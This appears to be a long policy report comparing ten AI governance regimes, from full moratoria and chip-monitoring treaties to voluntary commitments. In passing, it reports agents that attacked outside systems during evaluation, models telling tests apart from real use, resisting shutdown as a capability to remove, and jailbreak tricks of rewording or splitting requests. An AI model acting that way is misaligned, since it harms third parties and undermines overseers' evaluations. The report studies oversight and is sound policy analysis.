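# Ten ways to govern AI, from a full moratorium to voluntary commitments

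## What a governance regime controls and how regimes can be compared

A governance regime for AI is a set of rules about which AI activities people may carry out, who decides, how anyone checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. Regimes range from a state ban on companies building more capable systems to promises that companies make and may withdraw. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with input from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines a general-purpose model as one that can do many kinds of task, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can pay that, which is one reason governing the frontier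 looks feasible.

The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* defines its field as the study and shaping of the norms, laws and institutions that affect the research, development, deployment and use of AI systems. A rule can apply at any of those stages, and the choice of stage determines much of what it can achieve.

### The stages of a model's life

Suppose a company builds Hygeia, a frontier model that is very good at medicine. It reads scans, suggests diagnoses and proposes new drug candidates. The same knowledge of biology would also give some help to someone who wanted to make a dangerous pathogen.

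Hygeia begins as research, with a small team testing ideas about design and data in short runs on modest hardware. Few regimes cover this stage, because a small experiment looks like any other computing job from the outside.

The next stage is training. A model is a network of simple units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, software feeds the network enormous quantities of examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, because anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually written in FLOP. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would generally count a system as advanced from 10²⁵ operations upwards,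 according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips would need under twelve days. Running ten thousand chips unnoticed is hard, which is why many proposals apply controls at this stage. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computing at the time of use, neither of which would be included in a count of the initial run's operations.

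Testing comes next, though some of it happens during training. Some tests measure what Hygeia can do. Others are red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system do harm or break its rules. For Hygeia, that would mean trying to extract a usable pathogen recipe by rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues write that both tricks still sometimes work on current systems. They also write that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

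The company's staff run Hygeia before any customer sees it. (Running a trained model is called inference.) They may well use it to write code for its successor, and if models help build their successors with little human involvement, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposes legislation that would cover this stage in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As summarized in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his outline includes a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop a stronger one.

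A company can release a model in two ways. If it keeps the weights and lets customers send questions to its servers, it can log requests, refuse some of them and switch the service off. If it publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

The last stage is use by others. A hospital builds Hygeia into its emergency department, an insurer tries it on claims, and a start-up adapts it for vets. Much ordinary law, such as the law on medical devices or discrimination, applies at this stage and has little bearing on the model's training.

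Real projects are messier than this. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses three standard stages (design and development, testing and deployment, operation and monitoring) but warns that AI agents, systems that plan and act by themselves towards a goal, blur them. Tests before deployment poorly predict what an agent will do once it is running, and some of its risks belong to no single stage.

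### Ten regimes

| Regime | What the rule forbids or gates | Who decides | Stage at which it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full moratorium | All development above a set level, for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold | Legislature, or states by treaty | Training, sometimes research |
| Moratorium with shadow development | The same, but work continues out of public view, under an exemption or in breach | Government, which grants the exemptions; violators decide for themselves | Training and internal use |
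| Emergency-only use | All use except in a declared emergency or by named defenders | Government or an emergency authority | Internal use, release, use by others |
| Compute caps with red-teaming | Training runs or chip holdings above a limit; release of models that fail adversarial tests | Regulator, with testers | Training and testing |
| Certification-only deployment | Release without prior approval | Public authority or accredited body | Release |
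| Sectoral ban | AI in a named use or sector | Legislature or sector regulator | Use by others |
| Geofenced pilot | Use outside a defined area and set of conditions | Licensing authority, often local | Early use by others |
| Regulatory sandbox | Testing outside the terms of a supervised, time-limited programme, which may relax some rules | Regulator, which admits firms | Testing and early release |
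| Disclosure with audit and liability | Concealment; no prior approval, but the firm pays for harm | Company first, then auditors and courts | All stages, mostly after the fact |
| Voluntary commitments | Nothing in law | Company | Whichever the company chooses |

There is no official list of ten regimes. Each one here is based on a law, a bill, a detailed proposal or a working precedent, but another selection would be just as legitimate. *Advanced AI Governance*, for example, groups the proposals into pauses, licensing, safety practices inside laboratories and controls on inputs, then lists many new national and international institutions. Export controls on chips and local bans on data centres don't have their own rows here, although both can limit who trains which AI systems.

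The order from restrictive to permissive is also rough. A sectoral ban is absolute within its field but has no effect outside it. Emergency-only use may take a model away from people who already rely on it, while a moratorium on new training can leave every existing model in service. For a doctor who uses a model today, emergency-only use can therefore be more restrictive than the moratorium, even though it is ranked as milder. Regimes can also be combined. Sanders and Casar's bill would pause covered development until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, so the moratorium would lead to another regime. Developers similarly layer their own precautions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does less damage.

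### Six yardsticks

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, scored 17 governance proposals on 12 yes-or-no criteria, such as registration before training, third-party audits, liability and compute limits. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to "shut it all down" met all 12 criteria, and the institute's own proposal met 11. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* met one, because it did not advocate the replacement of humanity. Only four of the 17 would have limited compute. The grid shows what each proposal contains, but almost every criterion favours stricter proposals, and none covers what a proposal would cost, whether anyone could check compliance, or where AI work would go instead.

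Six criteria allow a fuller comparison. Risk removed is how much danger a regime eliminates, which for Hygeia means the pathogen problem and any damage the model might do when it runs as an agent. Benefits delayed or lost are, for Hygeia, the earlier diagnoses and new drugs that patients would have had. Ease of verification is how easily an outsider can tell who is complying. A large training run is easier to detect than an employee's use of a finished model, because the training run draws a lot of electricity and fills a building, while the employee's questions leave no trace outside the company.

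Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to places, actors or methods that the rule does not reach. A company might move abroad, or a less careful rival might build the same thing. Concentration of power concerns who ends up holding the model or the right to grant permission. Ease of reversal covers both whether a government can lift a mistaken rule and whether anyone can undo what the rule allowed. It matters because of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

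Under a full moratorium, the company never trains Hygeia. The model adds no risk and helps no patients, but it is unclear what laboratories elsewhere are doing. Under a moratorium with an exemption, a government laboratory trains Hygeia in secret. Outsiders can verify very little, and a handful of officials control the only copy. Under emergency-only use, the model stays on a locked server until a minister declares an epidemic. Cancer patients wait, and doctors have had no practice with the model when they get access.

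Under a compute cap, the company trains a smaller Hygeia and red-teamers attack it before release. How much medicine loses depends on how much worse the smaller model is. That gap should narrow as algorithmic efficiency rises, because the same compute then produces a more capable model, but the smaller model also regains the pathogen knowledge. Certification lets the company build the full model but makes it wait for an authority to study the evidence before releasing it. Staff may keep using Hygeia internally during the review, unless the rule covers internal use. A big firm can afford the paperwork more easily than a start-up.

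A sectoral ban on AI diagnosis keeps Hygeia out of clinics but does nothing about the pathogen problem, which never came from clinics. In a geofenced pilot, three hospitals in one city use the model, and the health authority can end the trial in an afternoon. The trial produces good evidence about misdiagnosis but almost none about misuse by strangers. In a sandbox, a regulator supervises Hygeia for a year and might waive some device rules. How much risk this removes depends on how much the regulator learns and whether it acts on what it learns.

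Under disclosure with audit and liability, the company can release Hygeia when it likes, provided that it publishes its test results, admits auditors and pays for the harm it causes. This works well for a misdiagnosis, because the patient can sue, but poorly for an epidemic, because the damages would be more than the company could pay. Under voluntary commitments, patients probably get Hygeia soonest. The company promises to block dangerous requests but can drop that promise at any time.

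### The political setting in late 2026

These choices became practical ones for American politicians in the second half of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, while under evaluation, attacked outside systems unrelated to their task. A rule that begins at release would not have applied to it. The second was AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI. He wrote that a pause made little sense to him in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones, but that an extra year or two now would be useful. He still opposes a halt, and in his November essay he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

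NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on the day that essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could loosen as confidence in safety measures grows. Both men run companies that would be subject to such rules, which makes their calls notable but is also a reason to examine the details closely, since the leading firms could bear heavy compliance costs better than smaller rivals. Casar's response to Amodei, in Common Dreams, was that AI too powerful for humans to control needs to be banned.

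Federal policy has stayed near the permissive end. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, and in September President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

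The November 2026 midterm elections gave the Democrats a majority of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, from January 2027, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They also cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres, but 21 were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), so the measures are weak evidence of national opinion.

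It is harder to predict what Congress will do with the result. Hashim suspects that a bill setting tough safety standards and requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved will pass in early 2027. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* treats gridlock as a real possibility until the 2028 elections, because Trump keeps his veto and the Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. The vote counts support this more cautious view, because overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, and the Democrats are about 31 and 11 short. Hashim's forecast therefore depends on Trump agreeing to sign. Hashim thinks he could, because the defeat may turn him against his closest advisers, and because AI companies have already begun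 to soften their opposition to regulation and will soften it further. The growing prominence of AI's risks would also make him more likely to sign, though Hashim grants that nothing is certain with Trump.

Current proposals cover much of the table. Sanders and Casar want the pause. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for enforceable federal safety standards and independent audits before release. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable when their systems cause harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person to do.

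## Full moratorium: halting frontier development everywhere

The pause that Sanders and Casar want belongs to the strictest of the ten regimes, the full moratorium. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter in March 2023 asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a second public statement, whose signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at practically every mental task, until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

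Neither text went into how a government would enforce a halt. Several detailed designs now exist, and they differ on what to ban, how to check compliance and when to lift the ban.

### How a halt works

AI progress depends mainly on computing power, algorithms and data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a durable halt would address all three, since progress in one can undo the effect of restricting another. Most designs for a halt start with computing power because it is the easiest of the three to observe from outside.

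*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a typical sequence, which begins with governments prohibiting training runs above a compute threshold. To verify compliance, they move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, where hardware mechanisms confirm that nobody is running a forbidden job or tampering with the equipment. They track chip production closely so that new chips go only to those data centres. They also restrict research that would make general-purpose models more capable or let developers spread one training run over many distant machines, because either advance would weaken the control on chips.

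Under this plan, people could keep using existing models, on the assumption that those models are not catastrophically dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training comes too late, and governments have to control inference instead. That is a much bigger job, because a cluster far too small to train a frontier model may still be able to run one. The assumption is weaker now than when researchers drew up the first of these designs, because the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems in 2026 consisted of models that had already been trained.

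Some of the monitoring hardware is still under development, but AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes starting without it. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read corporate messages and work logs. This needs no new technology, but each government would have to let a rival's officials into its most valuable firms. The inspections also would not cover undeclared laboratories.

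### A treaty built around the United States and China

The most complete draft of a global halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It is based on the view that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably share human aims, a task that researchers call alignment. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that no other industry is allowed to run a risk anywhere near that size. The 10% is a collection of guesses, but even 1% would be a risk that regulators of nuclear power would never accept.

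Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ban would rule out any new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale dangerous capabilities appear, and because better methods will produce a stronger model from 10²⁴ operations by the time a treaty takes effect.

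Monitoring chips makes the limits enforceable. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and start-ups. The threshold is this low because 16 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without a break, would need about two years to complete 10²⁴ operations, and few secret projects would wait that long. But the same chips would need only about a week to complete 10²² operations, so a run that legally requires approval could take place on an unmonitored cluster.

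To find the chips that companies and governments already own, the draft relies on sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because Beijing and Washington would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the machines, although tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some visits.

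The limits on research are the most contentious part of the draft. It justifies them on the grounds that the number of operations needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year, and at that rate a run of 10²² operations would match today's 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The treaty would therefore prohibit research towards more capable general models and research that would defeat the monitoring, but it would allow specific applications such as self-driving cars.

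To enforce this, governments would monitor researchers through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for these measures to cover. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in permitted training runs, since a new method would be a sign of forbidden research. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a data centre is easier to find than an idea for a better algorithm, which a researcher can keep in a notebook until they get chips.

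An executive council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members and a technical body to coordinate the restrictions and checks. With only two members, the council could change thresholds faster than if 190 countries had to agree. Other countries would have to join eventually, because Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developers to catch up within a couple of years otherwise. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them. A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and after that other countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the prohibited work. The draft is vague about those means, but its wording leaves room for sabotage and military force.

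The halt would last until it was safe to resume development, possibly for decades. Suggested tests for lifting the halt include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that a state that tracks chips and interviews researchers could use those powers for authoritarian ends. They reply to the last concern that, without a treaty, perhaps one to ten individuals would control the first superintelligence. That is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but less so if it is 50 years away, because people would live under the monitoring for decades before it protected them.

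### Taking away the chips that can train

Scher and colleagues concede that, because the MIRI draft leaves existing chips in use, a country that abandoned the agreement could start a large training run quickly. If the world had dismantled its AI chips and their supply chain, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose the AI services they use now. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published the "hardwired pause" as a working paper in early October 2026. It is meant to keep the services while removing the ability to train.

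An inference-only chip would run AI models but restrict the operations needed to train them. During inference, a chip combines the user's input with fixed weights. Training also requires the chip to work out how each weight contributed to an error and then change it. In one version of the inference-only chip, the manufacturer builds an approved model's architecture and weights into the circuits, so the weights cannot be changed.

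The pause would begin by halting production of chips that can train new frontier models, such as Nvidia's. Governments would register existing chips and verify that nobody was using them for training. Meanwhile, factories would start making inference-only chips, and as these became plentiful, owners would retire the older stock. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the paper, told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years. Three of the paper's authors write in Mint that it could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

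Proponents of a moratorium think governments could enforce it because so few companies can make advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. China has tried hard to build its own supply chain, but William Fithian, a statistician and one of the proponents, told Nautilus that it is not close to succeeding.

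Fithian also argues that a violator would have to hide an enormous training project while pretending that the chips were serving customers. OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Tax records would help a census of chips, because businesses save money by declaring expensive equipment. Those records are less likely to reveal a military data centre, though, and the plan needs the census to be nearly complete.

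The central component, inference-only chips, may not exist yet either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as a medium prospect that would take one to four years. Several current chips specialise in inference, but owners could probably adapt some of them for training without much effort. Designers would have to make future chips deliberately bad at training, and a government that wanted to cheat would put serious engineering work into reversing that.

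A second gap is that models could become more capable without further training. Holliday notes that the chips would stop an AI system from training its successor just as they would stop a person. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observed that recent gains have come partly from extra computing at the time of use, and the hardwired pause would make cheap, fast inference widely available. Hygeia's weights would stay the same for ten years, but hospitals, or someone who wanted to make a pathogen, could still run the model for longer on one problem or run a thousand copies of it.

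Chips built for a single model would be a much better investment under a moratorium, because better models would no longer arrive every few months. The Mint article also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. It warns that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrained them.

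In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026), who founded the campaign group Evitable, also focuses on chips, believing that governments can stop AI by targeting them and that voters want a pause on AI itself. The ballot measures on data centres, mostly in Ohio, are weak evidence for the second claim.

### A pause by American law

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced development. The usual threshold for the pause is 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft, so American companies could keep training models the size of DeepSeek-R1.

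*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two tests for superintelligence. A system meets the first if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It meets the second if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government.

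The bill's first test for superintelligence would cover a system that merely equals people at many tasks. Scher and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires a system to be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI at about human level in most fields. If he was right, a court might find that the bill had permanently banned a model that OpenAI had already released.

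A new cabinet-level agency, with a board of expert advisers, would enforce both rules. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or launching unauthorised cyberattacks. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke or evaded the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means forced dissolution.

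The pause would end once the agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. That condition doesn't depend on progress in alignment, so the length of the pause would largely depend on politics. A president who opposed the pause could shorten it by staffing the agency quickly and approving minimal rules, and a Congress that supported it could prolong it by withholding the agency's budget.

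The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using tools such as export controls against the development of superintelligence abroad. These measures would take time to work, and until they did, American companies would have to halt their work while others abroad continued.

### Whether rivals would stop

If the United States halted frontier development, the time a Chinese laboratory would need to catch up would depend on how much of its progress China makes independently. Scher and colleagues estimate about six months. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead but thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted.

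ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that catching up could take Chinese companies longer than the gap implies, because they benefit from "drafting", as a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. They train models on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American laboratories have proven, and pick up ideas from publications, gossip and espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

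ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. That conclusion applies to restrictions on computing power and delayed releases, which would still let American laboratories advance. If they halted completely, the follower would no longer benefit from new American progress, but it would keep advancing on its own. On these estimates, the United States would lose its lead after roughly a year of a purely American moratorium, and Washington would have to create a department and write its rules within that time.

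The heads of some leading laboratories have said they would slow down if others did. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes two such statements from early 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. By November, Amodei was calling a full stop infeasible and undesirable. Their conditions call for a joint halt, in which each side has to believe that the other is not cheating.

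The Mint article treats this as a repeated game. A government that cheats gains now but loses the benefits of cooperation in later years. Suppose that the gain is *g*, that cooperation is worth *c* a year more than an open race, and that a government values each year's benefits at a fraction *δ* of the previous year's. In the simplest textbook version, where discovery ends cooperation for good, cheating leaves a government worse off as long as *g* is less than *cδ*/(1 − *δ*). With *δ* at 0.9, the agreement holds if the gain from cheating is less than the value of nine years of cooperation. That limit falls to one year if *δ* is 0.5, which might describe a leader who expects to lose office soon.

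The formula assumes that a cheat can be punished in later years. If a secret project produced a superintelligence that gave one country a decisive advantage, other countries might have no later chance to punish it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this danger in a scenario that matches the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is open to view.

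Even if both countries comply, the pause becomes more fragile as chips accumulate. If a secret project would need a year to reach the frozen frontier when the pause begins, doubling its computing power twice would cut that to three months, and the other country would have nine months less to notice and respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a deal between equally capable countries holds only if the lead a cheater would need for a decisive advantage is long enough. A ban on making training-capable chips would slow their accumulation, which is a good argument for adding the hardwired pause to a treaty like MIRI's.

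A low threshold also helps, because anyone who cheats then has further to go. *AI Breakout Time* recommends one for this reason and cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose negotiators wanted to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The deal collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2018. The paper attributes the collapse to political pressures that had little to do with the deal's design. That may be true, but an AI pause would face the same kind of pressure at every American election, and Plan A's pause would have to survive at least one.

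Critics of a moratorium can point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises still have their arsenals, despite promising to negotiate disarmament. Supporters can answer that there are nine nuclear states today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there would be 15 to 25 in the 1970s. Mint argues that this history makes an agreement worth trying.

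The nuclear treaty's record is good for a policy meant to limit the spread of weapons, but much less encouraging for a full moratorium, which would also require the leading powers to restrain themselves. By MIRI's reasoning, superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so even as few failures as the treaty has had would be too many. The record is more encouraging for a pause that only has to last five or ten years, since most of the treaty's members have kept their promises for far longer.

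Some sceptics think the moment for a halt has passed. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that no single regulator commands the money, fear and expertise behind the race, and that governments should concentrate on the most dangerous uses. In its example, from June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its strongest models, which the company could do only by cutting off every user. Anthropic pointed out that people could already reproduce the weakness at issue in competitors' models. The episode shows that stopping one company achieves little. But the government did get the models switched off, which suggests that the obstacle to stopping several companies at once is more political than technical.

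### What happened to earlier moratoria

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976.

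Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with helping to keep research from advancing faster than the understanding of its risks. It adds that scientific rivals may restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. The 1974 pause mostly affected academics, who gave up a narrow set of experiments for a matter of months.

In the second biological case, the US government paused funding in October 2014 for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department had a procedure for reviewing such projects individually. The government could enforce the pause easily because it was paying for the work. It had no such leverage over foreign or privately funded laboratories, and nearly all frontier AI is privately funded.

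Neither a small academic community nor a funder of the research backed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed the moratorium that the signatories wanted if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

Companies sometimes delay development on their own. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports Amodei's 30 November 2026 announcement that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The announcement came 11 days after the company's stock-market listing, when investors might have preferred speed. But six weeks is a small fraction of the pause that any of the moratorium designs would require, and Anthropic's smaller research projects continued.

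### Whether the halt would end, and how

Both biology moratoria ended, which counts against the fear that a pause on AI would become permanent. But biologists only had to agree on precautions for experiments they already knew how to do, while the MIRI conditions require scientists to solve a problem whose difficulty nobody knows. The conditions may also be impossible to meet under the treaty, because a convincing record of controlling powerful AI might require practising on powerful AI, which the treaty forbids anyone to build. Amodei had a similar reason for thinking a pause made little sense in 2023.

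Plan A avoids much of this problem because development continues until AI reaches the level of top human experts, so researchers would have strong systems to study during the pause. But this means several more years of risk before the pause begins, and inspectors would probably have to monitor inference as well as training during it.

Scher and colleagues doubt that having AI systems do the alignment research would make a shorter halt enough. Early systems may be too weak for the hardest problems, and systems strong enough to solve them may not be trustworthy. The researchers accept that five years could reduce the risk substantially, but they would rather prepare for decades and end the halt early than find that they had planned for too little time.

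A fixed term, like the hardwired pause's ten years, guards better against a permanent halt but less well against restarting too soon. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something in between. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes common limits that would apply until developers could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text and tracks what it has learnt more directly than a count of operations does. Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be. A concrete milestone would be harder to postpone indefinitely than a scientific consensus.

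A moratorium may be more likely to collapse than to become permanent. A company with one of the last approved models would have a commercial reason to keep the halt going, but governments would be strongly tempted to end it. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They will face that choice more often the longer the halt lasts.

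When a halt ends, development might leap forward. If governments banned frontier development for five years while chipmakers kept doubling the world's stock of computing power every year, developers would have 32 times as much when the ban ended. The first new models could then be far stronger than any that safety researchers had studied. This stored-up potential is called a hardware overhang.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar leaps in other technologies and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but there are few historical cases in which a government froze a technology while its main ingredient kept getting cheaper. The size of the leap also depends on the design of the halt. The MIRI draft would let chips accumulate under monitoring but hold back research on algorithms. The hardwired pause would stop the growth in training-capable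 chips, although factories could presumably return to making them once it ended. A halt that covered only large training runs would produce the largest leap of the three, because both chips and ideas would accumulate. Amodei expects a smaller version of this effect at Anthropic, where continuing small experiments would win back part of the company's six-week delay.

Governments could make the leap after a moratorium more gradual by raising the compute threshold in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, with a period of testing after each one. They would have to agree on that schedule before the halt began, because a country with many idle chips would be reluctant to accept it afterwards.

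## Moratorium with shadow development

Shadow development is AI development that continues out of public view during a moratorium. A country with thousands of idle chips, for example, might not wait for the moratorium to end. The work can be covert or authorised. Covert work breaks the rules, so the authorities have to find it. Authorised work is legal because the law exempts a state programme, licenses a single international project, or restricts release while leaving companies free to train models. The authorities know where this work is happening, and the difficulty is whether anyone else can check it.

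### What gives a covert project away

Secret AI development is easiest to trace through chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. AI Frontiers proposes that the leading producers share their production and sales records, which inspectors would compare with the computing power each country declares. A large shortfall in the declared computing power would mean that somebody was hiding chips, although it would not show where.

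Electricity use can help locate hidden data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), roughly what 100,000 American homes use. A government could generate that much in secret, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers are of similar size. Hidden data centers are also getting harder to detect this way, because the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that trend continues, the same computing power would need only a tenth of the electricity in five years.

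Staff may also reveal covert research, and Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to detect it. Scher suggests rewarding them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to an informant's family. These incentives will become less effective as AI systems take over research, because copies of a model can replace staff who might have reported the work.

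Small experiments are very hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so a project will eventually need more chips to pass the frontier.

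A cheat might instead train a model inside a declared data centre and claim the chips were serving customers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips detects most such runs within a day. The best disguise in the paper went undetected for a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model.

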